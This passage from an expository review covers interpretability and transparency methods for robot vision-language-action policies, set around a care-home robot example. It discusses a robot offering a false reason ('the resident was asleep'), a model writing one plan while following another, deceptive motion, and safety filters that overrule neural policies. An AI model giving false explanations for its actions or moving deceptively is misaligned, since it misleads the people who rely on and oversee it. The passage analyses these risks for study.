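|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects are large. Rewording the instruction, the remedy most operators would try, was less reliable and once made things worse. Fifty successes in 50 attempts show only that the failure rate is at most about 5.8%, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for the 59 clean trials. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety.

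Probes are useful for explanation because they can sometimes read a robot's choice before it becomes visible. A display could warn that the gripper was heading for the rim while there was still time to stop it, although Buurmeijer and colleagues note that the eventual grip may not be readable early in the movement. Their approach also needs labelled examples, so someone must first think to ask whether the robot will grip the rim or the handle. In the care home, for example, nobody had a reason to build a probe for wet-floor signs until the robot turned round.

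### Features that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many separate features, few of them active at once, without people specifying the features in advance. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained several on π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. For the backbone of π0.5, the autoencoder turns 2,048 activations into 2,048 features, sets all but the 100 strongest to zero, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from those 100. This favours features that each account for a lot when they are active. To try to name a feature, a person watches the recordings in which it is strongest and looks for something they have in common.

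Swann and colleagues could make sense of 95 of 120 randomly sampled features (79%). One feature of π0.5 becomes active when the gripper is lined up above an object, just before a grasp. Another is active while the robot carries an object, and grows stronger as the destination gets closer. The researchers then added each of these features to the activations during simulated tasks. With the lining-up feature, the robot went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. With the carrying feature, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Both results fit the names people had given the features from the recordings alone.

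Most features were much less general. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then fitted a simple classifier based on how many recordings a feature appears in, how strongly it appears, and whether it comes in short bursts or stays on throughout. The classifier labelled about 97% of the backbone features in π0.5 as memorised after training on the simulated LIBERO tasks, compared with 89% after training on DROID, a more varied collection of recordings from real robots. For OpenVLA, the figure was over 99%. One memorised feature responds most strongly to picking up chess pieces in one office.

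With so few labelled examples, the exact percentages mean little, and Swann and colleagues recommend comparing models with each other instead. In that comparison, small and uniform datasets were associated with more memorisation, which is a concern for a maker who adapts a general robot to one care home using a small set of local demonstrations.

Memorised features count as interpretable in this study, and they could give an operator a useful explanation. "This movement follows a recording in which someone turned back here" doesn't include a purpose, but the nurse would learn from it that the robot was not responding to anything in front of it. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns users when a policy relies on a memorised sequence.

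They also report that many features with clear names had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a case in which probes could decode the relevant information more than 99% of the time, even though the fault lay later, in the part of the model that produces actions. Because a feature that is easy to read may have little effect on behaviour, stricter tests inject activations from one run into another.

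### Warnings of failure

An operator may care more about whether a robot is about to drop something than about its reasons. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of the next movement from the activations of π0.5's action expert. The probes' confidence was the best internal predictor of whether an attempt would fail, better than signals based on which parts of the image the network used. A comparison with probes retrained on random labels showed that the real directions mattered.

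Warnings of this kind can be very accurate under the conditions engineers built them for. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blocked part of the camera's view, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed attempts, a probe separated the steps shortly before failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. AUROC here is the probability that the probe scores a random step shortly before failure above a random other step, so guessing would give 0.5. When they shook the camera instead, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

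A warning is also useless if it comes too late. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed attempt. They saved the simulator's state at intervals, ran OpenVLA several times from each one, and looked for the moment after which it hardly ever recovered. Before that point, a predictor based on sparse autoencoder features reached an AUROC of 0.71. At a moderate alarm threshold, it caught 55% of failures in time and raised a false alarm in 25% of successful attempts.

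OpenVLA succeeded in only about half of these attempts, which makes the alarm look more useful than it would be on a more reliable robot. If a care-home robot completed 95% of its drinks rounds, an alarm with the same error rates would give about three timely warnings and 24 false ones per 100 rounds, and the nurses would probably stop looking at it.

Rogers and colleagues also generate descriptions of features automatically. A vision-language model watches the clips in which a feature rises sharply and describes what they have in common. It described one feature associated with failure as "gripper hovers close to the moka pot handle without moving the pot". Rogers and colleagues then tested whether each description could predict when its feature would be active in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions, but one description scored 0.42, worse than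 guessing. The descriptions report what a camera can see, so a person in the room could also have noticed the hovering. Rogers and colleagues offer the descriptions only as candidate explanations of why the attempt failed.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a method that also names the type of failure when the alarm goes off. On one set of simulated tasks, it named the right type 41% of the time for familiar tasks and 27% for new ones. The right type was among its top three guesses 76% and 66% of the time, respectively. Three guesses might help a technician decide where to look, but the first guess alone would often mislead a nurse.

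Engineers can also act on such signals without putting them into words. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* describes a method that pushes activations towards patterns typical of successful attempts. It reports that this raised success rates by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. It argues that the models often contain the knowledge they need but fail to retrieve it while generating actions.

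### Testing whether a concept mattered

The nurse could not tell from the heat map on her tablet which object had mattered. *Embodied Interpretability* partly addresses this problem by masking regions of the image and measuring how the predicted action changes, much as the engineers did when they erased the sign. But even a map that picked out only the sign would not show whether its colour, shape or position had mattered. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) presents BaTCAVe, a method that tests such properties directly and estimates the uncertainty of each result.

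An engineer starts with a behaviour to explain, such as avoiding an obstacle, and a concept that might explain it, such as darkness. The engineer collects examples that show the concept and others that don't, runs both sets through the network, and finds a direction in the activations that separates them. The concept's score is the fraction of test inputs for which a small step in that direction would push the network towards the behaviour.

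Usually many directions separate the two sets about equally well, and they may give different scores. BaTCAVe therefore estimates how probable each direction is, draws a sample of them, and reports the average score together with its spread. Sagar and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If no direction separates the examples accurately, the explanation is worthless.
- If the separation is accurate but the scores vary widely, several explanations fit and none is secure.
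- If the separation is accurate and the scores agree, they consider the explanation highly trustworthy.

In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a cube, data about the cube scored 0.98 ± 0.10 as an explanation of the upward movement, while the state of the gripper scored 0.39 ± 0.48. A spread of 0.48 is close to the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1, so an engineer who saw only the 0.39 would badly overestimate how much the method had revealed.

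Sagar and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box. They described the training to 20 engineering students and asked what the network had learned. Many expected it to recognise orange. BaTCAVe indicated that it relied on darkness instead, and when the researchers gradually changed the box's brightness, the network's confidence changed too. Retraining only the last layer made orange more important to the network, as the researchers had originally wanted.

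The same distinction would matter in the care home. If the robot turns back at any bright object, it will also turn back at a white laundry bag, and the nurse, having been told "I do that whenever a yellow sign is standing in the corridor", would not expect it to.

BaTCAVe's uncertainty reflects only doubt about the direction that represents darkness, given the examples someone collected. It does not include the possibility that the real reason was a concept nobody tested, which is why Sagar and colleagues say they cannot give a formal guarantee. The score measures how often a concept pushes in the right direction, not how strongly, so a concept with a tiny effect on every input would score a perfect 1. The method is meant for engineers and legislators who audit a robot, so an operator would need someone to explain the results.

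### Writing a plan before moving

Reasoning text needs no such translation. An ordinary VLA chooses an action *a* directly from an observation *o*, which here includes the instruction. A VLA that reasons in text does it in two steps:

1. It writes text *z* with probability π(z | o).
2. It chooses the action with probability π(a | z, o).

The robot could have invented the story about the sleeping resident after it turned round, in which case the story cannot have caused the turn. Text that exists before the movement, and that the policy takes as an input, could have caused it. But the second step also takes *o* as an input, so the camera image can influence the movement without passing through the text. If *o* were removed from that step, any difference between movements that wasn't due to chance would have to come from the text. That would also make the robot useless, because text written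 before it starts moving can't guide a gripper to a glass.

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, which is built on OpenVLA. Before each action, the model rephrases the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and writes the next movement, such as "move left". It then gives the gripper's position in the image and a labelled box around each object. On the drinks round, an operator might read that the current subtask was to return to the nurses' station because the corridor was blocked, and see a box labelled "yellow sign".

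In tests on a real arm, with 314 trials per model, the text improved performance. With a familiar camera view, the success rate was 66%, compared with 44% for an OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without text. With an unfamiliar view, the rates were 64% and 30%. Operators would therefore not have to give up performance to get an explanation. Text that covered only the plan and subtasks, without positions and objects, helped less.

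The text can also show where an attempt went wrong. In one trial, the robot was supposed to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. The text showed that the model had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, so the mistake was in recognising the object, not in moving the arm.

Zawalski and colleagues then let a person interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning text to reflect the remark, and the robot used the new text, unchanged, for five steps. On the hardest tasks, this raised the success rate from 32% to 80%. OpenVLA without reasoning text and the much larger RT-2-X received similar help through a changed instruction, but their success rates rose less.

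The best evidence that the text affects the robot's behaviour is that changing it greatly changed what the arm did. This shows that the text can redirect a movement, but operators usually ask about text that nobody has edited. The original text might have matched the original movement only because both came from the same image. Zawalski and colleagues found that text and action often correlate strongly, but they warn that reading the text is not a "bullet-proof" way to interpret failures, because the model could write one plan and follow another. Researchers have since tested this by altering or removing the text.

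The source of the text in the training data is another reason for caution. The demonstrations contained movements and instructions but no reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues used other models to add them afterwards. One program described the scene, another drew boxes around the objects, and a third derived labels such as "move left" from where the arm went over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini then used this information to write a plan and a short justification that fitted the known movements. The policy therefore learned to write what a commentator might say about a demonstration. If a demonstrator had turned back because a colleague called from behind the camera, Gemini would have had to find a reason in the picture, and the policy would have learned that reason.

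Writing out the reasoning also takes time, since Embodied Chain-of-Thought produces about 350 tokens per step and OpenVLA produces seven. Zawalski and colleagues saved time by updating the high-level parts of the text only every five steps, and this version performed slightly better in a small test. An operator who reads the plan may therefore see one that is several steps old.

Not every current robot model produces such text. ScaleVLA, for example, is large but writes none. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) names π0.5 and OneTwoVLA as models that, like Embodied Chain-of-Thought, alternate between text and action in a single network. It also mentions ThinkAct, in which a planner reasons and a separate controller moves the robot.

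### Choosing movements that fit the plan

Wu and colleagues start from the problem that a robot can write a good plan and then do something else. They trained a version of π0 to write down the whole plan, what it had already done, and what it needed to do next. On familiar tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the robot's movements did not follow the plan. For example, the robot might write that it had to pick up the soup next, but close its gripper on the cream cheese.

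Their solution uses the chance element in how a policy generates movements. After the robot has written the next step of its plan, it does the following:

1. It generates ten different action sequences for that step.
2. It runs each of them in a simulator to predict how the scene would look afterwards.
3. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted picture with the written step and answers yes or no.
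4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

On familiar tasks, this raised the success rate to between 94% and 97%. It helped more when the robot had to combine skills in new ways, beating earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues changed the background and the camera angle, the success rate was only 45%, but this was more than 17 points higher than the next-best method. Choosing among ten candidates took about a third of a second.

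All these experiments took place in simulation, where the robot could try out its movements in an exact copy of its world. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings, and neither would predict spilled water perfectly. The checker also makes mistakes, especially when something hides the gripper from view.

How often the robot's actions match its text depends heavily on the checker. Suppose 30% of the candidate sequences fit the plan. Ten independent candidates would then include at least one good one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the checker passes 95% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones, it would pass 28.5 good ones and 3.5 bad ones out of 100, so about 11% of the sequences the robot carried out would still not match its text. Only a better checker or a better policy would lower that figure, and generating more candidates would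 not.

Wu and colleagues call the match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", which is a different requirement from reporting what produced the action. Their method brings the two closer, because the plan helps to select the movements. If the robot writes "return to the nurses' station" and then goes there, it made those movements partly because they fitted that step. But the procedure doesn't check why the robot wrote the step. If it had written "return to the nurses' station because the resident is asleep", the checker would have passed the same movements, since the predicted picture would still show the robot at the station with the glass of water.

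## The view that people should understand a robot through its behaviour

Some roboticists conclude that people should be able to understand robots as they understand their colleagues, through behaviour. A nurse who sees a colleague set off towards the linen cupboard usually knows where he is going without being told. People who work together rely on this all day, although they can't inspect each other's brains. By the same standard, a nurse would understand her robot if she could predict its next action from its movements, and could change what it did by telling it something relevant. Researchers can test for both abilities without examining the robot's network.

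### Robots that develop among people

Sandini and colleagues doubt that a network trained on correlations can explain its decisions, and they propose an alternative they call artificial cognition. They would start with a robot that has only a few basic abilities and let it develop by exploring, acting and learning from human teachers.

Part of the case for this view is that people use their own experience of moving to understand how others move. At about six months, infants can reach for things and anticipate where another person's reach will end. They need at least another three months to become skilled at moving an object from one place to another and to anticipate that action in others. Among adults, basketball players are better at predicting whether a shot will go in than sports journalists, who have watched about as much basketball. If this carries over to robots, a nurse might learn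 surprisingly little from months of watching a robot that doesn't move like a human.

The first component of the design is a model of the robot's own body. Sandini and colleagues favour one that treats the body as a network of springs. To plan a reach, the robot applies an imaginary force that pulls the model's hand towards a cup. The pull spreads through the wrist, elbow and shoulder, each joint gives way a little, and the model settles where the tension is lowest. The robot uses the path the model took as its plan. The model's hand travels in a nearly straight line and speeds up and slows down smoothly, as a human hand does.

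The robot can also run the body model without moving, as a kind of mental simulation. It could imagine carrying the glass past the wet-floor sign and evaluate the result before deciding what to do. Sandini and colleagues call this ability prospection and consider it essential for safety around frail people.

The third component is learning through social interaction. Social motives, such as a need for approval, would keep the robot engaged with people, and it would learn to read and produce gestures, glances and facial expressions. Sandini and colleagues think the robot's developers should consult teachers more than computer specialists. They also suggest that people might trust such robots more readily if each came with a public training plan, a certified CV and a list of references.

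In *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, a 2025 follow-up, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso argue that if a robot has built up its skills much as people do, its human operator is more likely to see why it made a mistake and know how to correct it. They point out that people successfully train dogs despite sharing very little language with them.

### Cognitive penetrability

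Sandini and colleagues argue that designers should start from "cognitive penetrability" rather than explainability. They take the term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999) defines a process as cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals affect its result in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable because new information changes which answers a person tries. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, is not penetrable, because someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer.

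The nurse could test whether her robot is penetrable. A penetrable robot will carry on to room 12 if she tells it that the floor has dried, and will take the water to the dining room if she tells it that the resident has gone there. If the robot turns back at the sign no matter what she tells it, it is reacting to the sign much as people react to the illusion.

Sandini and colleagues put penetrability first because it lets people and robots communicate on the basis of shared values, which they regard as the foundation of trust. They do not spell out a further practical advantage, which is that someone who can change a robot's behaviour by telling it one relevant fact learns something about what that behaviour depends on. The engineers ran a similar test by erasing the sign from the recorded images, but the nurse can run hers in the corridor by talking to the robot.

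Some VLAs already respond to information in this way to a degree. Zawalski and colleagues' robot made good use of remarks such as "the cup is tall". But a robot can react to words without responding sensibly. For instance, rewording the instruction made Buurmeijer and colleagues' robot less likely to avoid the metal fork.

It would be unreasonable to require full penetrability, where a robot's knowledge and goals can influence all of its processing, since people don't have it either. Pylyshyn's main thesis is that what a person knows or wants can't influence an important part of their vision. People still understand one another, perhaps because they all experience the same illusions. A robot would make different mistakes from people, and a nurse would have to discover them one at a time.

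### Movements that reveal a goal

Legible motion is a narrower idea that researchers can measure. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictable motion and shows that the two can conflict. A movement is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot reaches straight for one of two cups close together, the movement is predictable but not very legible, because for most of the way it could end at either cup.

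Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into mathematics. They assume that the onlooker expects the robot to be efficient, where a cost *C* measures inefficiency. In their simplest examples, *C* adds up the squared speed over the whole movement, which makes a straight path the cheapest. The onlooker considers other paths possible, but their probability falls exponentially as their cost rises. From Bayes' rule and an approximation, Dragan and Srinivasa derive how likely the onlooker thinks each goal *G* is once the hand has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*:

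P(G | movement so far) = P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) / Z

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. V_G(S) is the lowest cost of reaching that goal from the start, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching it from where the robot is now. Z is the sum of the same expression over all the goals, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. If all the goals seemed equally likely at first, the most likely goal is the one whose remaining cost the movement has reduced most.

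Suppose a robot is reaching for cup A, with cup B next to it. Both seem equally likely at first and cost the same to reach from the start, so only the remaining costs matter. Partway along a direct path, the remaining cost is 6 to cup A and 7 to cup B:

P(A) = e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−7) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73

If the hand instead swings out in a wider arc, away from cup B, the costs at the same moment might be 6.5 and 8.5:

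P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88

The arc makes cup A slightly harder to reach but cup B much harder. The gap between the costs of reaching them grows from 1 to 2, and the onlooker becomes more confident.

A legible movement should reveal the goal early, so the legibility score is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

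The weight f(t) can be T − t, the time left in a movement of length T, which makes early moments count most. Suppose a reach takes three seconds and the onlooker gives the right cup a probability of 50% at the start, 73% after one second and 95% after two. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the score is about 0.65. An arc with probabilities of 50%, 88% and 98% at the same times scores about 0.71.

To generate a legible movement, a computer starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the legibility score. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear, and Dragan and Srinivasa's robot did the same, although nobody had programmed it to. But if three objects stand in a row, the robot cannot exaggerate a reach for the middle one without appearing to reach for one of the others. The most legible path may also pass closer to an obstacle than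 people expect, which a care home might not want.

### Tests with onlookers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two types of movement was statistically significant, but the type of movement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

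Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The direct reach matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each imagined a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to approach from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The formula needs a cost function that describes what onlookers expect, and these five people did not share one.

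A second experiment tested how much a robot should exaggerate. With two goals, the formula sets no limit, because a wider arc always raises the score. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 297 people to judge seven movements of the dot, from a direct path to a very wide arc. Wider arcs were easier to read up to a certain width, after which people's scores levelled off. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a movement. These participants were more confident, and more often right, with the medium arc than with the direct path or the widest arc. With the widest arc, they were also more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the movement can be, so that the robot does not exaggerate beyond the point where their model of the onlooker holds.

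Legible movement can also help people who are working with a robot rather than watching videos. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable movements improved performance when people and robots worked together on a physical task, and increased trust and comfort.

### When the robot and the person know different things

Dragan and Srinivasa's onlookers could see both objects. A nurse in a doorway may not see the second trolley that the robot is steering around, so the detour may make no sense to her. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry*, using a simulated room that contained an apple, a pear, a moving agent and a stationary observer with a limited view. Their agent tracks the information it has, what the observer probably knows, and what the observer probably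 thinks the agent knows. It then identifies the action most likely to reveal its goal to that observer, and takes it only if the gain in clarity outweighs the drawbacks.

Twelve students watched from the observer's viewpoint and pressed a key when they thought they knew which fruit the agent wanted. They saw an efficient movement, a legible one that ignored differences in knowledge, and a legible one that allowed for them. The results depended on what they could see:

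- When both fruits were in view, both legible movements revealed the goal sooner than the efficient one.
- When only the target was in view, the legible movement that ignored the difference made a detour around a fruit the students couldn't see, and they took longer to answer. The movement that allowed for the difference went straight to the target.
- When only the other fruit was in view, the efficient movement misled every student at first. Both legible movements reduced the number of wrong answers, but only the one that allowed for the difference also led to faster correct answers.

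The students were therefore faster when the robot's legible motion allowed for what they could see, but they were no more accurate than when it did not. They seem to have avoided mistakes during the puzzling detours by waiting longer to answer. Their questionnaires showed no clear preference between the two kinds of legible motion.

In a larger test with 695 simulated layouts, Fukuchi and colleagues replaced the students with neural networks trained to guess the goal. As they had predicted, the new method did better only where the agent and the observer knew different things. Twelve students are too few to support a guarantee, because even if all of them had answered correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

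### Removing the surprise from a plan

Differences between what a robot and a person know also make whole plans puzzling. Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and their colleagues developed two remedies for robots that plan with explicit actions, conditions and costs. Both use two models of the task, the robot's own and its estimate of what the person believes about the task. The robot finds the best plan under each model and compares the two plans. If they differ, the robot's plan will probably surprise the person.

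In explicable planning, the robot changes its plan to better match what the person expects, even if the new plan is less efficient. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and tells the person the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look best to them too.

Suppose the robot has to take water to room 12 and the nurse believes it can take three routes: the corridor in 40 seconds, the day room in 60 or the garden path in 80. The robot's model differs from hers in three ways. The robot can't open the fire door in the corridor, it has to crawl between the chairs in the day room, which takes 100 seconds, and the garden gate is locked. Its best plan is to go through the day room, but the nurse expects it to take the corridor.

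An explicable robot might take the corridor after all and wait at the fire door until someone opens it. A robot that uses model reconciliation would go through the day room and say, "I can't open the fire door." Once the nurse adds this fact to her beliefs, the day room becomes the fastest route she knows of. To find the fact, the robot takes each difference between its own beliefs and its estimate of hers, adds it to that estimate, and checks whether its plan is now the best one. If no single fact is enough, it tries pairs, then larger sets. Three differences give eight combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so a practical system needs an efficient search.

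The smallest explanation can also stop working. If the nurse later learns that the robot moves slowly through the day room, she will think it should have taken the garden path, which she believes takes only 80 seconds. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a more robust explanation, which no further fact from the robot's model can overturn. To give this explanation, the robot would have to mention both the fire door and the locked gate.

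When people ask "why", they often mean "why didn't the robot do what I expected?", and model reconciliation answers that question. But a false explanation can also remove the surprise. "The resident was asleep" would have done so for the nurse when the robot came back with the water. Model reconciliation rules out a false explanation like this only if its facts come from the model that the robot actually plans with. A robot with readable plans has such a model, but a VLA has only its weights. If engineers wrote a planning model afterwards to describe the VLA, the explanations would be no more faithful than that description.

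### What behaviour can and cannot show

All these methods depend on assumptions about the observer. The 88% figure for cup A holds for someone who considers only two cups and shares the robot's idea of efficiency. It would be wrong for the person who expected HERB to move one joint at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments also tested only whether movements with higher scores are easier to read, not whether 88% of people choose cup A when the formula gives 88%. A maker therefore could not use the formula's output as the success rate in a guarantee.

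Dragan and Srinivasa reply that a robot could learn an observer's expectations from movements that the person demonstrates. People could also get used to the robot, though in early tests this helped much less with unnatural movements than with natural-looking ones. A maker could also use the formula only to design the movements, and then test directly whether people understand them. It could promise, for example, that nurses in a particular building will correctly name the robot's destination within two seconds at least 90% of the time. Such a promise is unusually easy to check, because the robot's arrival soon shows whether each nurse was right.

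That quick check also protects people against deception. Dragan extended the same mathematics to deceptive movements, which make an onlooker mistake the robot's goal. A robot that swings towards cup B and then takes cup A misleads the person watching only for a moment, whereas people might never discover that a reason the robot gives, such as the story about the sleeping resident, is false.

A more serious objection is that behaviour can show a robot's goal without showing its reason for pursuing it. If the robot makes a clear, early turn in the corridor, the nurse can see that it is heading back to her station, and she can step aside or go to meet it. But even a perfect observer watching once could not tell whether it turned back because of the yellow wet-floor sign or a low battery, since either could produce exactly the same turn. The nurse could find out by moving the sign and sending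 the robot off again, but she would first have to suspect the sign.

Supporters can fairly answer that many people who work near robots don't need the reason for a robot's behaviour. A porter who meets the robot in the corridor wants to know which way it will go, and he can learn that sooner from a legible turn than from a sentence. Legible motion may be the most useful kind of transparency for him, but it would not be enough for the nurse deciding whether to send the robot out again.

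It is also unclear how well legible motion would work with the most capable robots. Fukuchi and colleagues' agent used a neural policy, and their method works with any policy that gives a probability for each possible action. VLAs that generate movements token by token give these probabilities, but newer ones that generate movements from noise do not give them directly. The robot also needs a list of the goals an onlooker might have in mind and an estimate of how efficiently it could reach each one. Dragan and Srinivasa could calculate these estimates instantly in simple scenes, but they describe cluttered scenes and arms with many joints as an unsolved problem.

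The developmental programme is much further from practical use. VLAs can already follow spoken or written instructions in many laboratory tasks, but no robot that started with an infant's abilities has developed to that level. In 2024, Sandini and colleagues wrote that most research had copied isolated abilities of young children without showing how one develops into the next. In 2025, they said that they still lacked a framework for combining the parts, and that both their own approach and robots based on large pretrained models were decades away from real application. They nevertheless argue that text, images and videos leave out much of what matters in working with people, such as guidance by touch. They also think that robots which learn by acting will generalise better, because acting shows them what causes what, whereas data collected by others mostly shows what tends to occur together.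 Both arguments are reasonable, but confirming them would require a working robot.

Sandini and colleagues want the robot to remember important episodes as people do, by reconstructing them rather than replaying a recording. They acknowledge that human eyewitnesses under stress can mix in fragments of unrelated memories. Engineers could trace the turn in the corridor to the yellow sign because they had the exact images and noise that went into the network. A robot that relied on a humanlike memory, even if it worked as intended, might instead give the nurse a clear and familiar-sounding account that combined two different evenings.

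## The view that safety can be guaranteed without intelligibility

Many safety engineers would start by asking how often the care-home robot completes its drinks rounds and whether it could hurt anyone on the way, rather than why it turned back. They think operators and regulators have what they need if the maker can show that the robot nearly always does its job and can prove that it never comes too close to a person, even if nobody can explain a particular movement.

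### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, writing about machine learning in medicine. Critics of black boxes expect experts to justify their decisions by explaining the causes involved, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold. London accepts that standard for bridges, because engineers know most of the causes that matter, but doctors often can't meet it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood, even after half a century of use.

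Persuasive explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing should count for more than a plausible account of the mechanism. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model can miss diseases that a more accurate one would have found. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) defends interpretability against this charge. The charge also assumes that simple models are less accurate, which Rudin denies in many cases.

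London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma. London thinks the real mistake would be to use the network for a question its data could not answer. He wants developers to name the exact task, test the system on it against the best existing alternative, look for circumstances in which its accuracy drops, and keep checking it once it is in use. Regulators would limit it to that task, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. A care-home robot might be approved only for carrying drinks along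 the ground-floor corridors during the day.

### Interpretability as a means to other ends

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that there is a black box problem. People who want interpretable algorithms usually mean that someone should be able to understand them, but they seldom define what understanding an algorithm means. Without a definition, nobody can judge whether a technical feature makes an algorithm understandable.

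Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. A research summary by Pedeferri (2021), also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison of causal explanations to people describing how their neurons fired when asked why they gave an answer. *Justifiability and AI* similarly distinguishes motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. On this view, taking water to a thirsty resident is the right thing for the robot to do, regardless of how its weights produced the action.

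Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and overlook other ways to reach it. The nurse's case supports this. She wants the resident to have a drink, and a message reading "Water not delivered to room 12" would be enough to make her act. The message gives no reason, but it would help her much more than the story about the sleeping resident.

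The complaint about vague definitions is much weaker once a maker specifies who must be able to answer which questions, and how often they may be wrong. Krishnan herself says that she has not made a "decisive case" for abandoning the concept. One purpose of interpretability is also very close to understanding itself. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, write that people can use a robot only if they can predict its behaviour. A nurse who can predict what the robot will do at the next wet-floor sign already has half of what intelligibility requires.

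### How a safety filter works

Medical software often advises a doctor, who can ignore it, whereas a neural policy moves the robot directly. In a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every tool that lacks an explanation. A robot needs something that can overrule its neural policy, as a doctor can overrule medical software.

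Engineers can add a safety filter for this purpose. The neural policy proposes a movement, and a monitor checks it against a stated limit, using measurements such as the distance to the nearest person. If the movement could break the limit, a simple fallback slows the robot, stops it or backs it away. The verified agent on Benjumea and colleagues' inspection robot is such a filter, and its designers did not need to know why the navigation software chose a path.

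A rule that only says "stop at half a metre" would act too late, because a moving robot needs room to brake. Control barrier functions solve this by lowering the permitted speed as the limit gets closer. The engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot that must stay 0.5 metres from a person, *h* can be the spare distance, where *d* is the distance between them in metres:

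h = d − 0.5

The rule is that the approach speed may not exceed 1 per second times the spare distance:

approach speed ≤ 1 × (d − 0.5)

At 1.5 metres the spare distance is 1.0 metre, so the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. At 0.7 metres it may approach at only 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it may not approach at all.

Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from a nurse and the neural policy proposes moving towards her at 0.6 metres per second while drifting sideways at 0.3. The filter selects the permitted movement closest to the proposal. It cuts the approach speed to 0.2 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy had proposed approaching at 0.1, the filter would have changed nothing.

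The proof that the robot never crosses the limit is short. A robot that always approaches as fast as the rule allows loses spare distance at a rate equal to the spare distance it has left, which gives

h(t) = h(0) × e^(−t)

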